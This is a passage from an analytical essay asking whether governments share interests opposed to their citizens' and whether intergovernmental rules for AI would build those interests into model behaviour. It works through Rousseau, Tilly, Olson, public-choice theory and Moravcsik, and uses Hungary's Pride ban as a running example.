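# Do Governments Share Interests Against Humanity's, and Would Their Agreements Pass Them On to AI?

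## The claim and what it means for governments to share an interest

Advanced AI systems follow rules about what they will do and for whom, and the companies that build them currently write most of those rules. A common proposal is for governments to write them together instead, through the United Nations or a new international agency, because governments together represent nearly everyone alive. One reason to be suspicious of this proposal is that almost all governments, though they quarrel with one another, want to monitor people, influence what people read and hear, have strong militaries, and keep outsiders from interfering. If these wants amount to a shared interest that sometimes conflicts with the interests of people in general, an agreement among governments could pass that interest on to AI.

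Suppose a government bans a march, people march peacefully anyway, and an official then asks an AI system to identify the organisers from photographs, posts and phone records. The request may be lawful in that country. Officials in many other countries would want the same help if the march had happened there, but the organisers would want the system to refuse.

Most elements of this case already exist in Hungary. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law banning Pride events. The law also allowed the authorities to use facial recognition on organisers and attendees, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Bans LGBT Pride Events* (2025). Attendees risked a fine of up to €500, about 40% of the median monthly salary, and organisers risked up to a year in prison, according to the factsheet *Hungary's Pride Ban*. More than 200,000 people still marched in Budapest. According to Ellerton's *Charges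 Dropped Against Budapest Mayor Over 2025 Pride Parade* (2026), prosecutors charged the city's mayor in January 2026, the European Court of Justice ruled in April that Hungary's anti-LGBT laws violated fundamental freedoms of the EU, and in June the prosecutors dropped the case because the facts in the indictment no longer amounted to a crime. They also dropped charges against a civic activist over the Pride event in Pécs, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges* (2026).

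General-purpose AI models get such requests too. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user apparently linked to the Chinese government who asked ChatGPT to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the organisers' names, and OpenAI banned the account.

Hungary is an awkward case for the suspicion, though. One government wanted to identify the marchers and passed a law that let it do so. But the court whose ruling ended the prosecution exists under treaties among governments, including Hungary's.

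### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Governments have interests of their own, distinct from the interests of the people they govern.
2. Nearly all governments share some of these interests, whatever their ideology.
3. A body of governments favours what its members share.
4. Whatever such a body decided about AI would shape how AI systems behave.
5. Therefore, AI systems would favour states where states and people conflict.

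No body of governments writes the values of a leading AI model today, so the conclusion is a conditional forecast, which affects what counts as evidence. A law that one government passes alone, like Hungary's, is evidence about the first two premises. Only agreements between governments are evidence about the third. There is very little evidence yet about the fourth.

The argument does not require governments to conspire. Many international conferences adopt a text by consensus, meaning only if no participating government objects. Close to two hundred governments could object to a clause that would take away some of their power, while a clause that harms only the governed may meet no objection, since the governed have no seat. Premise 3 need claim little more than that this rule has some effect on what is adopted. The size of that effect is less clear, because governments also answer to voters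 and courts, and a delegate can object on behalf of the governed.

### What the terms mean

A state is the lasting organisation that claims the sole right to use force and make law over a territory. The word "claims" is needed because, as *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) points out, criminal groups and security contractors also use force. A government is the people and offices that run a state at a given time. When Péter Magyar replaced Viktor Orbán as prime minister in May 2026, Hungary got a new government but remained the same state. The difference matters because a power that one government wins for the state usually passes to the next. Magyar has repeatedly spoken up for freedom of assembly, yet Ellerton notes that a month into office he had taken no steps to repeal Orbán's anti-LGBT laws, though a month is too short a time to read much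 into that.

An intergovernmental body is an organisation or conference of states, whose delegates make its decisions. Sovereignty is a state's right, recognised by other states, to rule its territory without outside interference. Srivastava and Bullock set out one reading in which sovereignty works like membership of an exclusive club, which lasts only as long as the members keep everyone else out.

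Humanity's interests are much harder to define. People disagree about religion, property, punishment and many other things. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) argues that human morality is plural and varies with context and history, so the idea of a universally moral AI is ill-defined. If this is right, nobody can say how an AI that served humanity perfectly would behave, and there is no fixed standard for judging whether governments would distort its values.

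The argument needs only some interests that nearly all people have, whatever else they believe. Safety from arbitrary violence is the clearest example, and freedom from arbitrary imprisonment is another. Refugees and stateless people have these interests as much as citizens do.

This modest sense cannot settle how much privacy people should give up so that the police can catch a murderer. On that question the state may well be on the people's side, since nearly everyone wants protection from murderers. A state's power to trace suspects conflicts with humanity's interests only when it exposes people to the plain kind of harm, as when police use it to find and jail the organisers of a peaceful march.

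Rules for AI can express state-centric or human-centric values. A state-centric value protects the powers of states even where this harms people, as in "help any lawful authority identify anyone it names." A human-centric value is justified by what it does for people, including people whom no government represents. An example is "never help to punish peaceful assembly." Who wrote a rule does not settle which kind it is. Governments proclaimed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at the United Nations in 1948, and it is among the most human-centric official documents.

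### How values enter an AI model

A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of human writing. As Sornette and colleagues stress, this writing includes laws, treaties and records of coercive bargains along with everyday kindness, and the model picks up all of these patterns. Further training on people's judgements of its answers makes some patterns more prominent without removing the rest. Many developers also write a model specification, a document that states how the model should behave and whose instructions it should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training Anthropic's model Claude and directly shapes the model's behaviour. The company and the law also set rules on how a model is used. For instance, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that China requires providers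 of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability.

Existing specifications already bear on the march. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI rules out any use of its models for persecution or mass surveillance and says that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* highlights a passage in Claude's constitution which says that Claude, like a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters, should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The two specifications leave open who speaks for humanity and who judges which power is illegitimate. A body of governments is an obvious candidate for both roles.

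OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue by themselves. The models should follow a chain of command that includes the specification and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. If a model works this way, its behavior depends heavily on who writes the specification, so premise 4 is at least plausible.

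Premise 4 has one small precedent, in which an AI specification referred to a text by governments. The 2023 version of Claude's constitution referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026). The 2026 version never uses the term "human rights", though some of its standards overlap with them. The developer chose the Declaration freely, without any intergovernmental body requiring it, and the values that passed from governments to the model were human-centric.

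### Parallel and joint interests

Two rulers can want the same thing and still have no basis for an agreement. Immanuel Kant illustrated this with a joke about Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V, in which Francis pledged to want whatever his brother Charles wanted, and both wanted Milan. Kant was attacking the argument that the desire for happiness could serve as a law for everyone because everyone has it. He replied that each person wants his own happiness, and that if everyone acts on that desire, the result is the extreme opposite of harmony.

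Francis and Charles had a parallel interest. Each wanted the same kind of thing for himself, so one man's gain could be the other's loss. A joint interest is one that several parties can advance together, so that they all gain.

We can take Kant's example a step further. The two monarchs could not both have Milan, but both stood to gain from a Europe in which princes, rather than the Milanese, decided who ruled the city. They tacitly agreed that only princes were entitled to compete for it. A class interest of governments is a joint interest like this one, which they have because they govern, whatever their ideology, and which they can serve at the expense of the governed. Many joint interests are not class interests. For example, all governments gain from preventing aircraft collisions, but passengers gain too.

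The distinction exposes a gap in the argument. Premise 2 is easy to accept if "share" means only that nearly every government wants an army and an intelligence service, but premise 3 requires joint interests. A conference can favour only what its members can gain together, and Francis and Charles could not both have Milan. The argument therefore supports no conclusion about AI unless the interests in premise 2 are joint.

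Karl Marx thought capitalists had both kinds of interest. In *Capital Vol. III Part II* (1894), he wrote that they form "a veritable freemason society" against the whole working class, although they have little affection for one another as competitors. He reasoned that capital moves from trades with low profits to trades with high ones until every trade yields roughly the same average rate. That average depends on how intensively capitalists as a whole exploit workers as a whole, so an owner gains when other owners drive their workers harder. In Marx's extreme case, this is true even of an owner who employs no workers.

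One can reject the economics and still use the pattern, but it requires a mechanism that passes one member's gain from his dealings with the people below him on to all the other members. Governments have no mechanism as consistent as an average rate of profit. Portugal's government does not become stronger when Hungary identifies marchers in Budapest. Governments do have looser connections. Protest can spread across borders, so less protest in one country may mean less next door. Exiles also organise from abroad, and a government that fears them gains if their host countries are willing to watch them. Both connections hold only in some cases, and the second sets governments against each other whenever the host sympathises with the exiles.

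AI models provide some evidence on this. Liu and colleagues put political requests to ten models and, in one experiment, changed only the place. Models from Chinese developers refused much more often when the activity concerned China than when the same activity concerned a foreign or fictional setting. This points to a parallel interest, since the refusals shield one government and do much less for the others. In another experiment, these models were less likely to help mobilise people than to help express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. That fits an interest that governments have as governments, since any of them might be wary of crowds it did not call out itself. Liu and colleagues cannot tell whether regulation, training data or some other choice by the developers produced the pattern, so it is evidence of what the refusals protect, not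 of what any official asked for.

Marx also saw that a common front breaks easily. He observed that buyers and sellers each value the common interest only as long as they gain more with it than without it. According to an English tract of 1821 that he quoted, people combine when none can get more than a given share of the whole, and compete when each thinks he can enlarge his own share, even if doing so makes the whole smaller. A race for military AI fits the second case fairly well.

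### Why a shared interest need not produce shared action

Even if an interest of governments is joint, they might fail to act on it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that, contrary to what many theorists had assumed, self-interested members of a large group will not work for something that would benefit them all. Each member enjoys the result whether or not he contributes, so each does best to leave the work to others.

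If a member receives a share *s* of a total gain *V* from something that costs *C*, that member will provide it alone only if *sV* > *C*. Suppose ten equal members would gain 100 between them from something that costs 20. The group would come out 80 ahead, but a member who provided it alone would pay 20 to receive 10, so none of them does. If one member's share were instead 30% of the gain, that member would pay the 20 and keep a profit of 10, and the other nine would benefit for free. This is a simple case of what Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

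Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". In an "intermediate" group, nobody gains enough to act alone, but the members are few enough to notice who is contributing, and whether they get what they want depends on whether they can organise. In a "latent" group, no single contribution is noticeable, so nobody has a reason to contribute without a selective incentive, which is a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual helped. Olson used this argument against Marx's theory of class. A factory owner benefits from a government friendly to owners whether or not he helped to install it, so if he is as calculating as Marx supposed, he will attend to his own business instead of helping.

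The United Nations has 193 member states, but by Olson's account that is not necessarily too many for governments to act as a class. His test is whether members notice one another's conduct, and governments follow one another's votes and treaties closely. He held that a group with very unequal stakes is more apt to act than an equal one of the same size, and governments have very unequal stakes in AI. He also considered getting organised a main obstacle for large groups, and added that a group already organised for some other purpose has overcome it. Governments already have embassies, standing conferences and the United Nations system. The roughly eight billion people they govern better fit what Olson called a latent group, one so large that its members don't notice whether any one of them contributes. On this point his theory supports the argument, because governments are better placed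 to pursue a joint interest than the governed are to resist it.

The consensus rule complicates matters. In a footnote, Olson considers a group that will go ahead only if every member pledges to contribute. Any member can then hold out for a bribe, and since all of them can do this, the group will probably end up with nothing.

How much this hinders governments depends on what serving their joint interest requires. Governments that wanted to hunt down one another's dissidents would have to spend money, share secrets and trust rivals, all of which are formidable obstacles. But they can leave each government free to hunt its own dissidents just by failing to agree on a limit. That takes almost no effort, and under a consensus rule one objector can block agreement. If governments do have a class interest, they will probably serve it more often by leaving rules out, or by writing rules with wide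 exceptions, than by elaborate cooperation.

### The four candidate interests

Srivastava and Bullock list what AI offers governments, and much of it is familiar: weapons that need less human oversight, closer surveillance of the population, and propaganda tailored to each recipient. They also describe a scramble for "sovereign AI". India has declared that it must have its own. A French government commission has warned that the country's lag in AI undermines its sovereignty and makes it dependent on others. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to hold back China. These governments want the same thing, but each wants it for itself, much as Francis I and Charles V both wanted Milan.

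The table sorts the four wants by whether governments hold them in parallel, jointly or both. The entries under "joint" are possibilities that follow from the nature of each want, and the evidence for whether governments have acted on them has to come from treaties and disputes.

| Interest | Kind | Where parallel, and against whom | Where joint, and against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance powers | Both | Each government spies on rivals and guards its own secrets: against other governments | Governments help one another to obtain data held abroad: against criminals, but also against dissidents and exiles |
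| Control of information | Both, mainly parallel | Each wants its own account to prevail, abroad as well as at home: against rival governments | All accept that each may control what its own people read: against readers, writers and publishers |
| Military strength | Mainly parallel | One state's advantage is another's weakness: against other states | All keep a free hand in the use of new weapons, or keep weapons from armed groups: against civilians in the first case, against those groups in the second |
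| Freedom from outside interference | Both, mainly joint | Each wants to be free of interference and may still want to interfere: against weaker states | All recognise one another's right to rule at home: against people who seek help from outside, and peoples without a state |

Military strength is the weakest candidate for a class interest. It is valuable mostly when a government has more of it than others do, and a government that agrees to leave a weapon unregulated also leaves it available to its enemies. Freedom from interference is the strongest candidate, because governments recognise it in one another and one government's freedom need not reduce another's. This right can also protect the governed, as when the people of a small country rely on it against a larger neighbour that threatens to invade. It harms them when their own government attacks them and the outsiders who might help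 have agreed to stay out.

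## Why a government's interests can differ from its people's

The argument's first premise is that governments have interests distinct from those of the people they govern. Jean-Jacques Rousseau made an early case for this in 1756, when he tried to explain why the kings of Europe would reject a peace plan that would have benefited both them and their subjects.

In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French cleric, proposed that Europe's rulers form a federation, with a congress to settle their disputes and a common army to enforce its decisions. Rousseau summarised the plan in *A Lasting Peace through the Federation of Europe* and judged it in a second essay, published in 1782, after his death. He had no doubt that the federation would keep rulers safe from invasion, help trade flourish, and make more than half of ordinary military spending unnecessary.

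Rousseau thought kings would refuse to join a federation because they want only to gain territory and to rule what they have more absolutely. A federation would stop them from gaining territory by fixing every border. He thought it would also threaten their absolute power, because it could not protect kings from rebellion for long unless it also protected their subjects from tyranny.

Rousseau added that the two aims support each other. War gives a king a pretext to raise taxes and keep a large army, which also intimidates his own people. An obedient people then supplies money and men for the next war. The king loses little himself, since he seldom risks anything but his subjects' lives. He does not seek peace for the sake of trade either, because other kings would gain from it too and he wants to be stronger than they are.

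Rousseau distinguished kings' real interest, which lay in peace, from their apparent interest, which lay in answering to nobody. Premise 1 depends only on the apparent interest, because governments act on that one. Rousseau also saw that the people inside a government can want different things. He wrote that ministers need war to make themselves indispensable and to find posts for their followers, even when the war harms the king.

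Rousseau offered little evidence for this beyond what his readers knew of European courts. His longest historical example is Henry IV of France, who, on Rousseau's account, won allies for an earlier federation by promising them private gains, such as Milan for the Duke of Savoy. Rousseau was describing absolute monarchs, and he hoped that nations would fight much less once kings stopped fighting. His translator, Vaughan, writing nearly three years into the First World War, replied that whole nations could be as mad for war as any monarch. When a people wants a war as much as its rulers do, the war is not evidence that their interests differ.

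### Protection for a price

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave Rousseau's suspicion a historical mechanism. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) compared the rulers who built Europe's states to racketeers, whom he defined as people who create a threat and then charge for reducing it. A government fits this definition to the extent that it protects people from dangers that are imaginary or that it causes itself. It is a legitimate protector when it shields them from dangers it does not control, especially if its price is low, and the same government can easily do both.

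Tilly illustrated the price with an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane. Suppose a prince needs 50 to hold off foreign enemies and keep his subjects in line, but collects 75 in taxes. The remaining 25 is tribute, his profit from his monopoly of force. Some subjects may profit too. A merchant who pays his prince 10 for access to world markets, while foreign competitors pay theirs 15, has an advantage of 5. Lane expected the amount of tribute to depend on who in effect owned the government. Citizens would keep it low, a monarch would maximise it, and officials would maximise it and also pay themselves high wages.

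The history Tilly cites is mostly about money. After losing Milan, Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from Paris merchants in 1522, at 12.5% interest, to step up his war against Charles V. The French national debt reached 300 million francs by 1595 and about 3 billion by 1715, or roughly eighteen years of royal revenue. In Britain, taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, and in general taxes seldom fell back to their old level after a war. These figures show that rulers made their subjects pay heavily for war, but not that the dangers were invented. Napoleon, for example, was a real danger. Tilly warned that the essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", though it drew on his longer research into the French state.

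He did not think rulers had planned any of this. They fought to hold off rivals, and the tax offices, police forces and courts grew up as a result. When ordinary people resisted hard enough, rulers conceded rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal. These bargains limited what rulers could do, because rulers needed credit, services and expertise that other people could withhold.

Tilly argues that many states that emerged from decolonisation developed differently. Their governments got weapons and military training from foreign patrons, so they had less need to bargain with their own people. Their armies often overshadowed every other organisation in the country. If he is right, a government's interests stay closer to its people's when it depends on them for what it needs.

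### Officials with aims of their own

Tilly's rulers were mostly kings and their ministers. Modern governments consist largely of elected politicians and career officials, and it is less obvious that they want anything different from the groups that put them there. In the 1950s and 1960s, many American political scientists treated government as an arena where these groups competed. Marxists saw it mainly as a way to keep property owners dominant. The sociologist Theda Skocpol objected that the Marxist view overlooks the state's "logic and interests of its own" (quoted in Miliband, *State Power and Class Interests*, 1983).

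Skocpol, in *Bringing the State Back In* (1985), collected evidence of state autonomy, in which officials form and pursue goals that do not simply reflect the demands of social groups, classes or society as a whole. One of her cases is Peru, where career officers who had studied economic planning and counterinsurgency seized power in 1968 and then tried to reorganise the country. Another is the development of pensions and unemployment insurance in Britain and Sweden, to which the political scientist Hugh Heclo found that civil servants had contributed more than parties or interest groups had.

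Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, studied a harder case, American policy on foreign raw materials, in which powerful companies had a great deal at stake. He found that presidents and the State Department departed from what the companies wanted mainly when military intervention or broad ideas about America's role in the world were involved. Skocpol thought he had not fully ruled out that business as a class had a more general influence.

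These cases are good evidence that officials can have aims of their own, but weaker evidence that those aims harm people. A civil servant who designs a pension scheme on his own initiative may be helping the public. Skocpol came closer to premise 1 when she hypothesized that every autonomous policy would strengthen the powers of the officials behind it, whatever else it did. But she also found that officials can gain and lose autonomy. American agricultural experts shaped farm policy in the 1930s largely by themselves, and in doing so strengthened a farmers' lobby that soon took over much of their influence.

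The sociologist Fred Block (1987), in *Revising state theory*, assumed that "state managers", the people who run the state, try to maximise their power, prestige and wealth within the limits that political rules and other classes set. The economy is a major limit. In his essay *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (republished in Jacobin), he reasoned that a slump cuts tax revenue and turns the public against the government. Investors therefore have a veto over policy without conspiring, since each of them can lose confidence and stop investing. The veto weakens in wars and depressions, which is when governments have expanded their powers most.

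One of Block's examples is Jimmy Carter's administration in the United States. Most of its leading members had belonged to the Trilateral Commission, a group of business and political leaders who favoured close economic cooperation with Europe and Japan. Yet in 1977 and 1978 the administration kept stimulating the economy to reduce unemployment, even though this weakened the dollar, strained relations with those allies and worried multinational companies. Block attributed this to the administration's interest in staying in power. If so, that interest set the government against big business and aligned it with people who needed jobs.

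The political theorist Timothy Mitchell raised a more basic difficulty in *The Limits of the State* (1991), arguing that the boundary between state and society is elusive and keeps moving, and that sharper definitions will not fix this. A police officer, for example, also pays taxes and may have a daughter who goes on protest marches. Asking what people gain from holding a particular office is therefore safer than assuming that everyone on the state's payroll wants the same thing.

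### How much a selfish ruler provides

Tilly and Block both saw dependence as a restraint on rulers. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996), Olson and his fellow economist Martin McGuire worked out how much good such a restraint can do. They begin with a bandit leader who holds a territory. A bandit passing through takes whatever he can carry, but one who stays has what they call an "encompassing" stake in the territory, because he gets a share of everything people produce there. He therefore limits his theft and pays for public goods, such as roads, courts and protection from other bandits.

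Suppose, using invented numbers, that people could produce 20√*G* if taxes did not discourage them from working, where *G* is spending on public goods. At a tax rate *t*, they produce only (1 − *t*) of that amount. The ruler collects *t*(1 − *t*) × 20√*G* and wants to maximize this revenue minus *G*.

The factor *t*(1 − *t*) is largest when *t* is 50%, where it equals 0.25. Any higher rate brings in less, because people work so much less. At 50%, revenue is 5√*G*, and one more unit of spending raises it by 2.5/√*G*. The ruler stops spending more when that gain falls to 1, which happens at *G* = 6.25. People could then produce 50 but earn only 25. The ruler takes 12.5, spends half on public goods and keeps the other half, which leaves the people with 12.5.

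By contrast, a government that wants people to keep as much as possible taxes them only to pay for public goods. People keep (1 − *t*)² × 20√*G*. Revenue must equal *G*, so √*G* is 20*t*(1 − *t*) and people keep 400*t*(1 − *t*)³. This amount is largest when *t* is 25%, which makes *G* about 14.1 and leaves people about 42.2, more than three times as much as the ruler leaves them.

So the ruler costs people a great deal, but he still provides almost half as much in public goods as the better government. He does this without caring about anyone, because he gets half of whatever people earn. But the calculation covers only goods that make people more productive. This ruler would build roads and courts, but he would tolerate a protest march only if that raised output.

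McGuire and Olson also proved that a ruling majority whose members earn their living in the market takes less for itself than an autocrat would. This is one reason to think elections may narrow the gap. How much less the majority takes depends on its share of all income. With the numbers above, a ruling group that earned a tenth of all income would set the tax rate at about 44%. One that earned a third or more would behave exactly like the better government, because any further tax would cost its members at least as much as it brought them.

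### If rulers need people less

Suppose AI takes over most work, so that people could produce only 4√*G* by their own efforts. The ruler's best tax rate is still 50%, but his best *G* falls from 6.25 to 0.25, and the people keep 0.5.

This fall does not by itself show that the ruler's interests have moved further from the people's, because the better government would also cut *G*, from 14.1 to about 0.6, as spending on people's productivity would achieve less. In both situations, people under the ruler keep about 30% of what they would keep under the better government. The gap widens only if the ruler has another source of income. Suppose that AI companies pay 50 in tax regardless of how the people fare. The ruler would keep this money, while the better government would stop taxing people, spend 4 on public goods and give people the remaining 46.

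| Situation | Government | Tax rate on people | Spending on public goods | Left for the ruler | Left for the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's work matters a lot (20√*G*) | Selfish ruler | 50% | 6.25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| | Serves the people | 25% | 14.1 | 0 | 42.2 |
| People's work matters little (4√*G*) | Selfish ruler | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| | Serves the people | 25% | 0.6 | 0 | 1.7 |
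| Same, plus 50 in tax from AI companies | Selfish ruler | 50% | 0.25 | 50.25 | 0.5 |
| | Serves the people | 0% | 4 | 0 | 54 |

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues fear that advanced AI will move real states towards the last situation. In their view, states serve human needs largely because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, as well as officials and judges, who can use their discretion or refuse an order. Even autocrats have had to educate their workforces, which Kulveit and colleagues think helped to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. If AI systems did the work and generated the tax revenue, a government would lose much of its reason to invest in people or listen to them. Competition would also push states to replace people, since a government that insisted on using them where AI was better might fall behind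 its rivals.

Their main real-world comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper on taxing AI use, makes this comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich and provide many citizens with public jobs and subsidised services, though their citizens lack political power. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. The oil states therefore suggest that rulers with independent income can more easily ignore what their people want, but not that such rulers always leave their people poor.

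The same paper urges governments to tax AI soon, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. But the tax would itself give governments an income that does not depend on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar problem with redistribution in general. In the last row of the table, people have 54, but 46 comes from the government. If the government stopped paying, they would have little economic power with which to object.

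Block's reasoning implies that officials would still have to please whoever keeps the economy running, which in a heavily automated economy could be the owners of AI companies. Governments might then serve those owners instead of themselves, but in either case their interests would have moved away from those of most people.

In a critical reply, *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that slows it down, such as people seeing what is coming and organising against it. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through.

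Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and suggest ways to strengthen human influence. They argue that resistance would be difficult because companies that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to sway politics and public opinion. Tilly's history partly supports Jedlička, since European rulers granted rights when people fought for them, but those rulers also depended on the same people for money and armies. Resistance is therefore more likely to work while governments still depend on people, as they do now, than after AI has replaced most workers. Nobody has observed a state that runs mainly on AI, so this part of the case for premise 1 is a forecast.

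### What people get from the state

This doesn't mean that people would be better off without governments. Olson observed in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that nobody has found a large society that got peaceful order by agreement among its individual members, which is what his theory of large groups predicts. People get order from an organisation that can make everyone pay. In the invented example, people produce nothing if nobody spends anything on public goods. That exaggerates, but it explains why they may prefer even a selfish ruler, who leaves them 12.5, to no ruler.

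Much of what governments want for themselves is useful to the people they govern. A government that cannot collect taxes cannot pay teachers, and one that cannot defend its borders may leave its people under a worse ruler. Courts that make a country easier to tax also let tenants sue landlords.

This objection rules out the broad version of premise 1, in which whatever strengthens a state harms its people, but not a narrower version. Officials and the public can want the state to have the same power and still disagree about how much it should cost and who may check its use. This disagreement is easiest to see over safeguards, which are limits on a state power such as a court warrant or a right of appeal. A government that wants to use its police on peaceful marchers without asking a judge is therefore evidence for premise 1, but one that only wants a capable police force is not.

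## How agreements between governments can work against the governed

A government that wants to read people's messages without asking a judge usually has to get past parliament, the courts and eventually the voters. An agreement with other governments may let it avoid all three. Several economists and political scientists have argued that governments use agreements this way, and their work is the main theoretical support for premise 3, that a body of governments favours what its members share. They describe collusion of governments, meaning cooperation that frees governments from control by their own citizens.

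Their examples come mostly from taxes, money and trade, and mostly from Western Europe. Applying their arguments to police powers or AI requires a further inference, as does applying them to dictatorships.

### Less competition between governments

Firms in a cartel agree not to undercut one another, so their customers have to pay the agreed price. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan applied this idea to governments in *The Power to Tax* (1980). They assumed that a government raises as much revenue as it can. One restraint they identified was that people and businesses can leave for a place that offers them more for less tax. Once governments agree on a common tax rate, people have much less to gain by leaving. Brennan and Buchanan therefore thought that the governments within a federation should have to raise their own revenue without agreeing on common rates.

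In the earlier example of McGuire and Olson's model, which used invented numbers, the selfish ruler left people 12.5, while a government that served them left them 42.2. Suppose an identical ruler governs next door and people can cross the border for free. Each ruler must then leave people more than the other does to attract them, and both raise their offers until neither makes a profit. The best offer a ruler can make without a loss is to do exactly what the better government does, so people get 42.2 even though both rulers are selfish.

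If the rulers then agree to tax at 50%, they do not get their old profits back, because they can still compete for people with roads and courts, and each ends up spending everything he collects. At that rate he collects 5√*G*, where *G* is his spending on public goods, so *G* rises from 6.25 to 25 and people keep 25. To reduce what people keep to 12.5 again, the rulers must also agree to limit their spending, and each can gain by breaking that agreement. A cartel of governments is therefore harder to run than the comparison suggests.

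Most people also cannot move so easily. A nurse with a mortgage stays where she is, while a multinational company can shift its profits to another country without moving its factories. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax. By Brennan and Buchanan's reasoning, the agreement looks like a cartel, but it could benefit the nurse, whose own taxes may have been making up for what the companies avoided.

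In 1986 the economist Roland Vaubel extended the suspicion from tax agreements to international organisations in general. He worked in public choice, a field that assumes politicians, officials and voters respond to incentives much as buyers and sellers do. Frey (1983), in *The Public Choice View of International Political Economy*, adds that voters often gain too little from being well informed about politics to justify the effort. Vaubel did not accept the lofty aims in an organisation's charter, or the reasons ministers give to the press, as evidence of why the organisation exists. He concluded that international organisation has a built-in tendency towards collusion at citizens' expense, even when politicians are not unusually wicked.

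Much of Vaubel's own work concerned money. If one government prints too much, its currency falls and savers can switch to a sounder one, but they have fewer alternatives if several governments tie their currencies together and all print too much. In 1978 Vaubel warned that the European Monetary System, which was about to limit exchange-rate movements between its members, might make inflation worse. Inflation in France and Italy instead fell sharply during the 1980s, when both belonged to the system. It also fell in many countries outside the system, so membership may not have caused the drop. Still, a plausible mechanism for exploiting people had not produced the result he feared.

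Vaubel objected to people who welcome agreements between governments regardless of their content, but he did not think international organisation was undesirable in general. He also worried that collusion would discredit and crowd out agreements he considered plainly good, above all those that remove barriers to trade and capital movements.

Common rules for AI could reduce competition too. At present, someone whose government makes local models refuse to discuss a protest can sometimes use a foreign model, and a developer can withdraw from a country whose demands it dislikes. If every government required the same refusals, neither would have an alternative. Whether people would lose from this depends on what the rule requires, since a common rule against helping to hunt protesters would also leave a government that wanted to hunt them without an alternative.

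### Getting round parliaments at home

European governments handed some of their powers to common institutions, but *Why the European Union Strengthens the State* (Moravcsik, 1994) argued that integration gave national leaders more control at home while limiting what they could do abroad. Moravcsik wrote that leaders form "executive cartels", in which each helps the others loosen the constraints that parliaments, interest groups and other domestic actors impose.

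Moravcsik's theory is about who controls four things in domestic politics: the agenda, the procedure for making decisions, the information people have about an issue, and the ideas that can justify a policy. An international negotiation can shift control of all four. For example, an interior minister might want the police to obtain phone records without a warrant, but know that a parliamentary committee would insist on one. She could take the matter to a conference of interior ministers instead.

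Only governments take part in the treaty negotiations, which are held in private. By the time parliament sees the text, it can accept or reject the treaty but not amend it. Rejecting it would mean reopening negotiations with dozens of countries, perhaps without result. If members complain that the measure doesn't require a warrant, the minister can reply that other governments insisted, and almost nobody outside the negotiations can check. She can also point out that all of Europe considers the measure necessary. If a later parliament changes its mind, the country may have to leave the treaty and lose whatever was useful in it.

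A minister can therefore benefit from secrecy, from shifting blame abroad and from a commitment that is hard to reverse. Moravcsik found signs of similar advantages in European practice. In 1974 the heads of government created the European Council, where they met several times a year with one assistant each. The former British prime minister Edward Heath recalled that its main purpose was to let leaders propose compromises that ministers, officials or domestic groups might otherwise have blocked. In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher's government accepted majority voting on the rules of the European single market. According to one account that Moravcsik quotes, this had an unstated benefit for the government, because the House of Commons would have less say on trade and demands for protection from foreign competition would be easier to resist.

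That bonus may have been good for most British people. Firms that want protection from imports usually want to charge their customers more, so a government that gets round them can serve the public. Moravcsik says that freedom from narrow interests often helps governments achieve shared gains. His evidence therefore supports the claim that international cooperation strengthens the negotiators. Premise 3 requires more, because the argument's conclusion is about agreements that harm the governed.

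Parliaments can also resist. The European Parliament was weak when Moravcsik wrote, but many international agreements now need its consent. In February 2010 it rejected an agreement that gave American investigators access to Europeans' bank-transfer data. Negotiators added safeguards, and the parliament approved the new version in July. It could only accept or reject each version, but its willingness to reject one gave it considerable influence.

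Many parliaments are reluctant to reject an agreement their government has already reached. *Legislatures and Foreign Policy* explains that a country that does so may damage its reputation and do worse in future negotiations. Members of parliament also have little to gain from opposing an agreement, because their re-election depends more on other issues than on foreign relations. ICLE, an American law-and-economics think tank, complained in 2026 that a voter can remove a mayor but has no real way to hold the World Health Organization's executive board to account. Voters in a democracy can punish their own government for what it supported there, but few will ever find out what that was.

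Secrecy also has an innocent explanation. Weller (1999) points out in *Demokratie in der Globalisierungsfalle* that negotiators need a broad mandate, since they cannot trade concessions if a vote at home has already fixed their position. Each side also tends to harden its position in public debate, while in private it can suggest compromises it would not dare to raise in front of an audience. A minister who is honestly trying to stop river pollution would therefore want to negotiate in private, as would the minister in the example.

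### Governments that tie their own hands

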